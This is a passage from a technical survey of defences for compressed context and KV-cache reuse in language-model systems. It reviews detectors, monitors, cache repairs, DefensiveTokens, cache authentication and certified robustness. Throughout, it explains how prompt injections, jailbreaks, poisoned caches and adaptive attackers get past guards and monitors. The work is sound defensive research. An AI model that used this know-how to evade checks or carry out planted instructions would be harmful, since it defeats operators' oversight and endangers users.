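Narendra (2026) applied the idea to guard models in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*. Guard models are separate models that read a text and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". ESLD stops the guard partway through its layers and applies a linear classifier to the hidden state at the last token. This saves time because the guard doesn't have to write a verdict. Narendra tested four guards on direct attacks in user prompts and indirect attacks in outside content, using only datasets the classifier had not been trained on.

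The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on attacks and on harmless texts, so guessing scores 0.50. On indirect attacks, the guards' written verdicts scored 0.50–0.72 and ESLD scored 0.91–0.92. The ranges were much closer on direct attacks, at 0.72–0.83 for the verdicts and 0.77–0.84 for ESLD. Across all eight comparisons, ESLD scored 16.4 percentage points higher on average and was 3.29 times as fast. It took 49–87 milliseconds per 1,024-token text, compared with 171–365 for the full guards.

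Part of the gain on indirect attacks may come from the choice of data. The attacks came from injection benchmarks, which contain tool outputs and retrieved documents, while most of the harmless texts were general prompts and the rest were company emails. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the format of a benchmark rather than the attack. Harmless tool outputs would be a better comparison.

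ESLD also doesn't solve the problem of unreadable memory, because the guard still has to read the text. An operator could apply the same method to the main model's hidden states after it receives compressed vectors. The operator would have to train the classifier on compressed examples, because compression shifted these states in Nguyen and Lin's tests.

A detector can be highly accurate without separating attacks from clean text by a wide margin. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained three small models to recognise clean sentences, sentences with instructions added at the start or end, and sentences disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters and similar tricks. All three models were about 99% accurate. In one of them, clean and disguised sentences were 24.3 units apart on average in the embedding space,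 but the closest pair was only 1.02 apart, which is less than the average distance between two clean sentences (1.71).

Mashaido and Das call this latent embedding collapse and conclude that the detectors are fragile, but their evidence is limited. The minimum distance depends on a single pair of sentences, and they applied the disguises at random, so some "disguised" sentences may have been nearly unchanged. They also made their data from templates and did not try to exploit the overlap. Their result is a reason to test a detector's margins as well as its accuracy, but it doesn't establish how often an attack would succeed.

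In general, an attacker who can adapt to a classifier on internal representations may be able to fool it.

### Turning memory back into text

An operator who has vectors but no text can decode the vectors and run a text filter on the result. This could catch the plain harmful requests that Nguyen and Lin's models answered in compressed form, but it would work less well on attacks whose wording decodes inaccurately, or on vectors that affect the model differently than their decoded text would.

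Decoding is slow because the decoder writes one token at a time. Recovering a 512-token document takes 512 steps, whereas a model can read it in a single pass. If the system uses a document only once, decoding it for a check would probably take more time than compression saved. Checking makes more sense for stored memory, which an operator can decode once before many uses.

An operator could also compress the decoded text again and see whether the result matches the original vectors. If $G$ is the decoder, the check measures

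$$\lVert C(G(Z))-Z\rVert.$$

A large distance would suggest that $Z$ is not the compressed form of the text it appears to contain. Benign documents that decode badly would also produce a large distance, so the operator would need to know how large the distance normally is. No published study seems to have tested this as a defence.

When the source text is available, the operator can compare it with what survived compression. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose breaking a context into separate commitments, such as a user's decision or a safety rule, and measuring how many can be recovered afterwards:

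$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{critical commitments recovered}}{\text{critical commitments in the source}}.$$

If an operator's instructions contain five critical rules and four survive, recall is 0.8. Measuring recall would expose an attack that makes the compressor drop a safety rule. Trukhina and Vashkelis also say that safety policies should apply to the original context, the extracted commitments, the compressed form and the decompressed text. But their small study did not involve an attacker, and the method can't protect a rule that it fails to extract.

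Dabirsiaghi tested a narrower comparison against real attacks on coding agents' summaries. The defence checks each statement that the summary attributes to the user against the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and downgraded 2% of the legitimate content. On the same data, adding a rule to the summarization prompt to resist injection stopped only 13–25%. The reported figure for the best published classifier defence is 67%. The comparison works well because the system still has a trusted record of what the user said, which vectors passed from another system usually lack.

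### Checking outputs and actions

A filter on the model's output can work regardless of how an attack reached the model. If a compressed request gets past a model's refusal training and the model writes harmful instructions, the output is ordinary text that a filter can check. But an output filter is unlikely to catch an attack that changes a product recommendation, such as which phone to buy, because the altered recommendation looks like any other.

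Actions can be easier to judge, since an operator can compare them with what the user authorised. *AGATE* (2026) describes the software that runs an agent's tools as the natural place for this check, because every action the model starts passes through it. But programs and remote services triggered by the agent may cause effects that this software can't observe. An attack can also consist of individually legitimate steps, such as reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message.

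To catch such attacks, a monitor has to consider the whole record of the agent's work, which can be very long. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the record into 16 vectors with a compressor trained to recognise unsafe behaviour. The judge then receives both the vectors and the full record, because the vectors alone could omit important details. TRACE was up to 12.6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest competing detector, but this comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the vectors. Like SecurityLingua, TRACE uses compression to draw attention to part of the evidence without discarding the rest.

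Another option is to keep untrusted content away from the agent that can take privileged actions. In *Twin Agent* (2026), that agent receives only a short hint from a second agent, which reads the content but can't take privileged actions itself. Limiting the hint's length restricts how much an attacker can pass through it, although a short hint could still contain a false account number.

### How much does a second filter add?

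The benefit of using several filters depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a system receives 10,000 documents, 10 of them malicious, and uses two filters. Each filter catches 90% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

These figures are realistic for a good filter on familiar attacks. The jailbreak classifier in the *SecurityLingua* tests wrongly refused 2.1% of ordinary questions. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that measures how far an injection shifts a text's embedding, and reports accuracy above 93% with under 3% false alarms.

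One filter alone would catch 9 of the 10 malicious documents and flag about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the flagged documents would be malicious. The table shows the expected results with a second filter:

| Filters and rule | Malicious documents caught | False alarms | Share of flagged documents that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Two, independent errors, block if either flags | 9.9 | 396 | 2.4% |
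| Two, independent errors, block if both flag | 8.1 | 4 | 67% |
| Two, fully correlated errors, either rule | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |

If the two filters make independent errors, running both lets the operator choose between catching nearly every attack and having very few false alarms. The second filter only adds overhead if the errors are fully correlated, because it then always gives the same result as the first.

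If the same text classifier ran before compression and again on accurately decoded text, its errors in the two runs would be almost fully correlated. A text filter and a check on actions use different evidence, so their errors should overlap less. Those errors are still unlikely to be fully independent, because an attacker can keep rewriting a document until it passes both.

Using two filters also can't make up for poor detection by each one. The highest detection rate in any of those tests was 17% of *CompressionAttack*'s edits. Two detectors with that rate would together catch 31% if their errors were independent.

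An operator can save money by decoding and checking only the documents that a classifier on the compressed vectors has flagged. In the example, the system would decode about 209 documents instead of all 10,000. It would block a document only if both filters flagged it, so false alarms would fall from 200 to about 4 if the filters' errors are independent. But the system would never decode the one in ten malicious documents that the classifier misses, and an attacker would need to fool only one of the two filters.

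## Can compressed context be repaired or authenticated?

Instead of blocking a compressed context, an operator can try to repair it by changing the vectors so that the model behaves more as it would have with the original text. Several repairs restore most of the refusals that models lose through compression or cache transfer, but there is little evidence that they make a model ignore planted instructions. Authentication can show that nobody altered a cache on its way to the model, but an unaltered cache of a malicious web page can also pass this check.

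### Pushing compressed memory towards refusal

Nguyen and Lin call their repair Memory Steering. To find a direction that leads to refusal, they compressed 312 prompts with ICAE, half of them harmful, and compressed each prompt again with a short note saying that it violated the model's safety guidelines. If $m_k(x)$ is memory slot $k$ for the prompt $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the note, the steering direction for that slot is the average difference

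$$\Delta_k=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[m_k(\tilde{x})-m_k(x)\big].$$

When a new request arrives, the method adds this direction to every slot, scaled by a chosen strength $\alpha$ and by a gate $p_k$:

$$m_k'=m_k+\alpha\,p_k\,\Delta_k.$$

The gate is the small classifier that estimates whether a slot encodes unsafe intent. With $\alpha=2$, a slot with $p_k=0.9$ moves by $1.8\,\Delta_k$, and one with $p_k=0.02$ barely moves. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests:

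| Steering strength | Mistral v0.2, AdvBench | Mistral v0.2, HarmBench | Llama-2, AdvBench | Llama-2, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (compressed, no repair) | 20.4% | 16.5% | 91.0% | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 41.9% | 24.0% | 98.1% | 86.5% |
| 1.0 | 67.3% | 39.5% | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 50.0% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 57.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Request as text | 62.7% | 57.5% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

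At the highest steering strength, Mistral refused more AdvBench requests than it does when they are given as text, and on HarmBench it matched its text refusal rate. This suggests that steering makes the model more likely to refuse in general, which may be enough for plainly harmful requests, but doesn't restore the exact signal that compression removed.

Steering had little effect on the quality of answers to harmless prompts. Gemma-3-27B compared steered and unsteered answers to 156 harmless prompts. At the highest steering strength, it rated Mistral's steered answer better 31 times, the unsteered answer better 27 times, and the two as tied 98 times. Llama-2's results were similar. Both answers in each pair came from compressed prompts, so this comparison doesn't measure how much compression itself reduced quality.

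If the gate can tell most harmful prompts from harmless ones, an operator could refuse every request it flags. Nguyen and Lin don't compare Memory Steering with this simpler option.

They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the method. The gate depends on $w^{\top}m_k$, so an attacker who can set the vectors could try to lower this value. Lowering it from 2 to −3 would reduce $p_k$ from 0.88 to 0.05 and remove about 95% of the correction. An attacker who can only write text would find this harder. The method also needs a fixed number of memory slots, so it doesn't work with ARC-Encoder, whose output grows with the text.

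### Changing which tokens a cache keeps

AnchorKV, the correction that Ni and Lao propose for cache eviction, changes how FastKV chooses which tokens to keep. FastKV gives each token $t$ an importance $a_t$ based on attention, and AnchorKV subtracts a penalty if the token looks harmful:

$$\text{score}_t=a_t-\lambda\,\bar{a}\,h_t^{+}.$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To get $h_t^{+}$, Ni and Lao take the average keys of harmful prompts at one layer, subtract those of similar harmless prompts, and use the difference as a "harm anchor". They measure how far each token's key points along the anchor and penalise only the part above a threshold. They exempt the first four tokens and the 30% of tokens with the highest importance, since the model may need them to write a coherent answer.

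In their data, harmful prompts typically scored 0.33 above the threshold. With $\lambda=10$, the importance score of a token that far above the threshold would fall from the average, $\bar{a}$, to $-2.3\,\bar{a}$, and FastKV would almost certainly drop the token unless it was exempt.

At this setting, the success rate of AdvPrompter jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68% to 13%. The average score on LongBench, a set of 16 long-context tasks, fell from 47.6 to 46.6, a smaller drop than FastKV itself caused (49.2 to 47.6). But the jailbreak success rate rose again to 55% at $\lambda=100$ and 78% at $\lambda=300$, probably because such large penalties remove too much of the prompt, so operators can't assume that a larger penalty is safer. Each figure comes from one random seed and one target model.

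It isn't clear why AnchorKV works. Ni and Lao attributed the weaker refusals to FastKV dropping parts of the harmful request, yet AnchorKV makes harmful-looking tokens more likely to be dropped. It may help by leaving the model without a usable request. This would fit *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, which reports that ordinary cache compression makes some optimised and encoded jailbreaks fail by evicting their malicious content. The success rates again come from a keyword count, so a model that apologised for not understanding the request would count as refusing.

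### Correcting a cache from another model

When a cache comes from another model, the operator could start by retraining the mapper that translates it. Baser and colleagues retrained a Qwen mapper on its original text plus 500 conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They tested it with a source model modified to stop refusing. Harmful requests succeeded 51.6% of the time with the original mapper, about 32% with the retrained one, and 20.5% when the target model read the requests itself. Retraining thus removed about 60% of the increase over direct reading. It couldn't remove the rest because the mapper still translates whatever the source encoded, including the source's tendency to comply.

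Lin and colleagues designed VReparo for caches that one model reuses from another. It corrects the cache after the mapper has run. For every layer and attention head, it learns a linear map and an offset that together move the reused values closer to those the target model would have computed. Training keeps the correction small, and the operator chooses its strength by checking that the target doesn't refuse too many safe prompts.

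In Baser and colleagues' tests, VReparo worked well when both models had normal safety training. The success rate of role-play jailbreaks on Qwen fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the 26.4% rate when the target reads the prompt itself. But with the modified source, plain harmful requests still succeeded 26.7–56.2% of the time on Qwen, compared with 18.8% normally. In one Llama setting, VReparo also reduced the GSM8K maths score from 42.8% to 5.6%. Its rule for choosing the strength left six of eight poisoned Llama mappers uncorrected.

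These failures led Baser and colleagues to develop HandoffGuard, which they trained against the modified source. For each token and layer, it adds a correction to the converted key $k$ and value $v$:

$$[k;v]\leftarrow[k;v]+r\,U\,\mathrm{GELU}\big(D\,[\hat{k};\hat{v}]\big).$$

The matrix $D$ compresses the normalised key and value, $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{v}$, to 64 numbers. GELU is a standard nonlinear function, $U$ expands the result to full size, and $r$ scales it to the size of the token's own vectors. $U$ starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. The guard for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral has about 10 million parameters, compared with about a billion for the mapper. On long prompts, the guard takes 3.6–8.2% of the time the target would need to read the text, so most of the time saved by the transfer remains.

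The training objective compares two versions of the target. One reads the prompt $x$ itself and gives its normal reply $y^{\ast}$, and the other receives the corrected cache:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t\le 32}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_T\big(\cdot\mid x,y^{\ast}_{<t}\big)\,\Big\|\,p_T\big(\cdot\mid G_{\phi}(M(C_{S'}(x))),y^{\ast}_{<t}\big)\Big).$$

$G_\phi$ is the guard, $M$ is the mapper and $S'$ is the source, which alternates between the normal and the modified model. Training covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the model usually either refuses or begins to comply. The guard has to reproduce the target's normal reply, not a refusal, so harmless prompts should still get their normal answers. The training set had 400 harmful prompts, 400 harmless ones and 200 that only sound harmful.

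There is a standard version and a stronger one, whose training also included small changes to the source's input embeddings. This is how often plain harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded:

| Target | Reads the request itself | Modified source, no guard | Standard guard | Stronger guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
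| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

The standard guard brought every target within 4.5 percentage points of its normal rate. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points compared with an unguarded transfer, and GSM8K scores rose by up to 10. The stronger guard also returned harmful requests to about their normal position along the target's refusal direction.

The guard was less reliable in conditions that differed from its training. With a different type of mapper, the stronger version left the success rate on Qwen at 33.8%, although retraining it for that mapper lowered the rate to 19.6%. On Llama, both versions made one kind of jailbreak template more successful (45–62%) than it is when the target reads the text itself (29.6%). The tests used the same modified source models as the training, so they don't show how the guard handles others.

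HandoffGuard failed to stop 73–88% of harmful requests from an attacker who knew its weights. Operators would therefore have to keep the weights private, which is difficult if they want to publish the guard with an open model.

### Would these repairs stop a harmless-looking instruction?

Baser and colleagues also tested the Llama guards against planted instructions, with Meta-SecAlign as the target. With the standard guard, the target followed 10.0% of the planted instructions, down from 29.6% without a guard. But it also refused 24.2% of the inputs that contained one, up from 7.4%. If every additional refusal replaced an instruction that the target would have followed, refusals would explain 16.8 of the 19.6 percentage points. With the stronger guard, the target followed none of the planted instructions, but it refused 94% of the inputs that contained one and 18% of the clean inputs.

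Meta-SecAlign normally ignores the planted text and completes the user's task. A refusal is safer than following the attacker, but it lets anyone who can edit a web page stop the assistant from using that page.

The guard may not even produce a refusal when the planted instruction looks harmless, such as one to pay the rent into a different account. The instruction in this test told the model to print "Hacked!", and Baser and colleagues suspect that the guarded target refused because that resembles a harmful request.

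Memory Steering and AnchorKV would probably have the same difficulty. Both rely on a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but a planted instruction is often dangerous because of who wrote it. "Send the report to this address" is a normal request from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page. A measure of harmful content can't distinguish the two, because the words are the same.

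HandoffGuard's objective is more promising than its training data. The objective rewards the target's normal reply, and Meta-SecAlign normally ignores instructions planted in a page. Baser and colleagues could therefore train a guard on pages with planted instructions without changing the objective, but they leave this to future work. A fair test would use harmless-looking instructions and measure how often the target completes the user's task. Counting only successful attacks would favor a guard that makes the target refuse everything.

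Another option is to recompute part of the cache. *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (Kang and Yoo, 2026) studies the reuse of a cached passage after different text. The method generates two draft tokens from the reused cache, finds the cached tokens that receive the most attention from the draft, and recomputes their keys and values. This restored accuracy on GSM8K to the level of a full recomputation, while in most cases still reusing most of the cache entries.

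Kang and Yoo found that the choice has to be fine-grained. Choosing individual tokens removed 49.5% of the cache error beyond what random choice would remove, and choosing blocks of 64 tokens removed 10.6%. Deciding only whether to reuse each cache as a whole removed none.

The experiments measured accuracy, not safety, but the approach could also help with security. If a hardened model recomputes the keys and values of a web page, its training against prompt injection can affect them. The model would need the page's text, and it would have to recompute the tokens that matter to the attack. Attention from a draft may be a poor way to choose those tokens, because the draft comes from a cache that the attacker may already have influenced.

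### Hardening the receiving model

An operator can also prepare the receiving side for bad vectors in advance. Adversarial training in embedding space searches for a small change $\delta$ to the input embeddings that makes a harmful reply more likely, then trains the system to give its normal reply anyway. HandoffGuard's stronger version used this method on half of its training steps.

When attackers could change the source's input embeddings by about as much as in training, the stronger guard cut their success rate from 53% to 20% on Qwen, from 68% to 38% on Ministral and from 83% to 43% on Llama. These rates were still above the targets' normal rates of 12–27%, and larger changes defeated every system tested. This seriously limits the defense on a server that accepts soft tokens, because an attacker can place a soft token as far from any word's embedding as the server allows.

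The training also made the models more cautious with legitimate users. Llama refused 14.0% of safe prompts designed to sound harmful, compared with 6.8% without a transfer. It also refused 87.4% of harmless requests phrased as role-play. Baser and colleagues recommend the standard guard for most uses. Their experiment trained the guard and left the target's weights unchanged, so it doesn't show how well the target would do with the same training.

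Soft tokens can also be a defence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, put five optimised vectors in front of a model's normal input to make it ignore planted instructions. If $t$ stands for these vectors, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the desired reply, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=-\log p\big(y\mid[t;x]\big)$$

and changes only $t$, which is about 20,000 numbers. Half of the training inputs contain a planted instruction. The desired replies come from the undefended model's answers to the clean inputs, which helps to preserve its usual style. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave the vectors out, and the model then behaves exactly as before.

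With DefensiveTokens, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed an average of 0.24% of the planted instructions on a benchmark of more than 31,000 cases. Retraining the models gave 0.20–0.51%, and the three alternatives that leave the weights unchanged gave over 11%. Instructions that an attacker had optimised with GCG were harder to stop. DefensiveTokens cut their success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%, and the best of the three alternatives left it at around 70%. The attacker in these tests knew the defensive vectors but couldn't change them. DefensiveTokens don't address jailbreaks.

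These experiments used ordinary text. If the untrusted content is supplied as soft tokens, the model still computes their keys and values after processing the defensive vectors, so the defence could in principle still work. A developer would probably have to retrain the vectors on compressed documents. The defence is less likely to work on a cache from another model, because that model computed the keys and values without the defensive vectors. Meta-SecAlign lost most of its protection in this situation. It would make more sense to give the model that reads the page its own DefensiveTokens, though nobody seems to have tested whether their effect persists through a mapper.

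### Keyed manifests

An attacker who can write to a cache in transit or in storage can change it directly, without crafting text to get past these defences. One response is to check caches for unusual numbers. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero rejected any specialist agent whose keys were much larger than the others'. This caught every cache with random or enlarged numbers and rejected no honest ones. But when an attacker with full access to the model optimised a cache while keeping its numbers at a normal size, accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.7% and the check rejected none of the 65 caches. A trained detector did no better once the attacker optimised against it too.

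Brito and Baquero therefore turned to authentication, which doesn't have to judge whether a cache looks normal. The sender attaches a manifest, a short record of what it sent, and a tag that requires a secret key $K$ to compute:

$$\text{tag}=\mathrm{HMAC}_K\big(\text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ H(\text{statement}),\ \text{tensor details},\ H(\text{cache})\big).$$

$H$ is SHA-256, a function that reduces data of any length to a 256-bit fingerprint, and HMAC is a standard way to compute a tag from a message and a key. The statement is the visible text that the agent sends with its cache. The receiver fingerprints the cache that arrived, recomputes the tag and rejects the cache if the two tags differ. Including the session stops an attacker from resending a valid cache in a different conversation.

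In tests, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These results mostly test the software, not the cryptography, since guessing a valid 256-bit tag is practically impossible. The main test compared stored records of the caches because the earlier experiments had not saved every number. In separate tests on actual tensors, the check rejected a cache after a single value was changed.

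Brito and Baquero did not measure how much time fingerprinting adds in a production system, but their agents sent 279 MB of cache per question. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, which is a plausible speed, fingerprinting that cache would take roughly 0.3 seconds at each end. Brito and Baquero estimate that the whole answer takes about 2.4 seconds when the agents work in parallel, so the delay would be noticeable but not prohibitive.

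The system also needs a rule for what to do after a failed check. Dropping the affected specialist and keeping the others gave 33.8% accuracy on the main set of questions, about the same as without an attack. Replacing the specialist's cache with its short visible statement gave 18.5%. On a second set, the two options gave 45% and 46%, so the better choice depends on the task.

HMAC uses one shared key, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. This is fine within one company, but an operator who buys caches from another company would need public-key signatures to prove later who had produced a bad one. Even a legitimate change to the cache, such as conversion by a mapper, invalidates the tag, so the operator must check the tag before the mapper runs and protect the converted cache separately.

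### A watermark inside the cache

A watermark puts the proof of origin into the cache's own numbers. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, use a secret key to select 16 of the 128 dimensions in each attention head and a pattern $\sigma$ of plus and minus ones. They then add a small amount $\alpha$ to each selected number, with the sign given by the pattern. For the values,

$$\tilde{V}_{s,j}=V_{s,j}+\alpha\,\sigma_{s,j}.$$

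The verifier multiplies each number by its expected sign. Since $\sigma_{s,j}^2=1$,

$$\sigma_{s,j}\tilde{V}_{s,j}=\sigma_{s,j}V_{s,j}+\alpha.$$

The first term averages to about zero over many positions because the signs are unrelated to the cache's natural values, leaving $\alpha$. With the wrong key, $\alpha$ also averages to about zero. The verifier repeats the calculation for the cached keys, combines the results into a score, and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01.

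Beheshti and Xu tested a keyed watermark on 1,500 cache handoffs between Qwen3-4B agents. Correct keys always scored at least 0.291 and wrong keys at most 0.007, so there were no errors. In a test with shorter caches, 0.4% of wrong keys scored above the threshold. Caches copied from another question always passed at first, but only 1 in 500 did once the key also depended on the question. The watermark had little effect on GSM8K accuracy, which was 92.4% with it and 92.0% without it.

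The trouble is that tampering doesn't remove the watermark. Beheshti and Xu describe it as fragile, meaning that any harmful change should break it, and they report 100% detection under every attack. What they detected in these tests was the watermark, however, and by their own rule a cache with a detectable watermark passes. Their results for single changes to the cache make this clear:

| Change to the cache | Score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
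|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Stored with 8 bits per number | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Shift along an attack direction | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Random noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Strong random noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

All five caches would pass the threshold. Raising it can't solve the problem, because the harmless 8-bit version scores lower than the cache whose attack direction ruins the answers. A keyed manifest would reject every altered cache in the table. It would also reject the 8-bit version unless the sender computed the tag after reducing the precision, which is easy to do.

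Beheshti and Xu also used the scores of individual layers to identify all 17 layers that an attack had changed. But they did this by comparing 500 caches before and after the attack, and an operator who receives a cache has no clean copy to compare it with. In one altered layer, the average score fell only from 0.136 to 0.122. They suggest using typical scores as a baseline, and it would be useful to know how often that works on a single cache.

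The watermark is better at revealing that an agent has discarded its input. In these systems each agent adds to the cache it received, so the first agent's watermark should remain at the end. It was present in all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of 500 runs where the second agent discarded its input and made up new content. Separate tags for each agent's part of the cache should give the same protection and also reveal any changes.

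KVMARK is currently slow. Adding and checking the watermark together took 378 milliseconds for a cache of 14 tokens, and Beheshti and Xu say the time grows in proportion to the cache's length. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 27 seconds. They attribute the slowness to inefficient code and expect large improvements. Dropping tokens from the cache also breaks the watermark, because its pattern depends on their positions.

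### An authentic cache can still carry an attack

Authentication shows who produced a cache and that it is unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the source text was benign. Suppose the coding assistant's cheaper model reads a web page with a planted instruction, computes the cache correctly and signs it. If nobody changes the cache in transit, the main model's server verifies the signature and passes the planted instruction on intact, even though authentication has worked correctly.

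The table shows how a keyed manifest on the sender's cache would handle the main attacks:

| Attack | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the cache in transit or in storage | Rejected |
| Someone resends a valid cache in another session | Rejected |
| An honest model reads a malicious web page | Accepted |
| The attacker controls the sending model and its key | Accepted |
| A poisoned mapper converts the cache after the check | Accepted |
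| A deleted text has influenced the cache of a harmless passage | Accepted |

The last case is easy to overlook because both the passage and its cache can be genuine. In the attack from *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, for example, an authentication tag on the stored response would be valid even though the discarded reasoning had shaped the response's cache.

Brito and Baquero's manifest does not cover the text that a specialist read. A sender could add a fingerprint of that text, including anything the system later deletes, and an operator could then confirm that a filter had checked the same text beforehand. This would connect the cache to the filter's verdict, but only if the sender fingerprinted the text it actually used. To verify that, the operator would have to run the sender's model on the text and compare the caches, which takes as much computation as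 producing the original cache.

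## What security guarantees remain possible?

An operator who has to recompute a cache to verify it could instead compute every cache from the start and accept only text from outsiders. This gives the strongest guarantee available for compressed context, but it stops only attackers who supply vectors. Other guarantees cover more attacks and are weaker:

| Guarantee | What it rules out | Main assumptions | What remains possible |
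|---|---|---|---|
| Closed channel | Vectors that no accepted text produces | The operator runs the compressor and protects the stored vectors | Any attack written as text |
| Certified radius | A different verdict after a small change to a vector | The change is shorter than the radius, and the original verdict was right | Attacks with different wording |
| Restricted actions | Unauthorised actions, whatever the wording | The software knows which content to trust | False answers, and false data in permitted actions |
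| Measured detection | Nothing for certain | Future attacks resemble the tested ones | Any attack the tests missed |

### Accepting only text

Let $X$ be the set of texts that a system accepts from outsiders, and let $C$ be the compressor, which the operator runs. The only memories an outsider can make the system store are

$$R=\{C(x): x\in X\}.$$

These reachable memories make up a tiny part of the vector space. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about $2^{8{,}688}$ texts of 512 tokens. A memory of 128 vectors, each with 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, has $2^{8{,}388{,}608}$ possible settings. Texts of that length can therefore reach at most about one setting in $2^{8{,}379{,}920}$.

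An attacker who optimises vectors must be able to use the resulting vector. If the system accepts only text, the attacker has to find a text that compresses to that vector, and for nearly all vectors no such text exists. Accepting only text also blocks the attack in which someone controls the source model in a cache transfer, which worked in every setting that Baser and colleagues tested.

The guarantee does not restrict an attacker who writes text, because every memory they could produce was already in $R$. Meta-SecAlign, for example, lost most of its protection when it answered from another model's cache, even though the attacker had only planted text. An attacker can also search for a text whose compressed form has the desired effect, as HijackKV does, and the guarantee does not limit how successful that search can be.

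The guarantee becomes much stronger if $X$ is small. If a system accepts only a form with three fields and 20 options for each, there are 8,000 possible inputs, so the operator can compress all of them and test how the model responds. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *LLM Censorship* that lists of approved inputs and outputs prevent surprises but make a model much less useful. An assistant that reads web pages can't restrict its inputs this way.

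Closing the channel also requires the serving software to return the right cache. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examines three connectors, which link a serving program to a shared cache store. None receives the version of the model's weights or the identity of any adapter (a small add-on that changes how the model behaves). A request can therefore get a cache that an older version of the model computed from the same text, and that version may not have had injection training. The connectors also don't receive the secret value that vLLM's developers recommend for keeping customers' caches separate.

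### Certified robustness to small changes

Some systems have to accept vectors from elsewhere. For these, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee against small changes. They developed it for images, but it applies to any vector. Take a classifier that labels a vector as safe or harmful. The smoothed version adds random noise to the vector many times and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. No change to the vector shorter than

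$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can alter this verdict. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, $p_1$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and $p_2$ is an upper bound on the probability of the next. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With only two labels, the formula becomes $r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. If $\sigma=0.1$ and $p_1$ is at least 0.99, the radius is $0.1\times2.326\approx0.23$.

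The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. For that classifier, moving the vector a distance $d$ lowers the probability of the original label to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-d/\sigma)$. In the example, that probability is 91% at a distance of 0.1, 63% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.233, where the verdict can change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

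The operator has to estimate $p_1$ by sampling, and needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same label to be 99.9% confident that $p_1$ is at least 0.99. The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has a typical length of 6.4, about 27 times the certified radius. Images tolerate such noise fairly well, but even they lose a lot of accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and only 12% at a radius of 3. It isn't known how well compressed text tolerates noise.

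A certified radius in embedding space guarantees little about a differently worded instruction, because rewording can move the vectors much further than 0.23. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the compressed vectors of edited text had a cosine similarity of about −0.50 with the originals. If the vectors had unit length, they would be $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$ apart, more than seven times the radius. Conversely, a rent notice with the landlord's account number and a forged one with the attacker's might compress to nearly the same vectors. If they are closer than the certified radius, the classifier has to give both the same verdict.

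The certificate is therefore most useful against accidental errors, such as rounding in storage. It could also limit an attacker who can make only small changes to a cache, but an operator who has the original to measure those changes against could use that instead.

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words because there is nothing halfway between two words, so researchers have adapted smoothing to text using other kinds of randomness. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly hides parts of the prompt from the model's attention. SmoothLLM, an earlier method, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the attack's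 success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It instead allows a small probability that the attack still works.

If that probability is 20% for each copy and the system takes a majority vote over 11 copies, the attack wins the vote about 1.2% of the time. But the 20% has to be measured on known attacks, so the guarantee covers only attacks that are at least as fragile. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a newer method of this type that works with closed models, along with a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. Smoothing is better suited to jailbreaks that depend on exact wording than to a false account number in a plain sentence.

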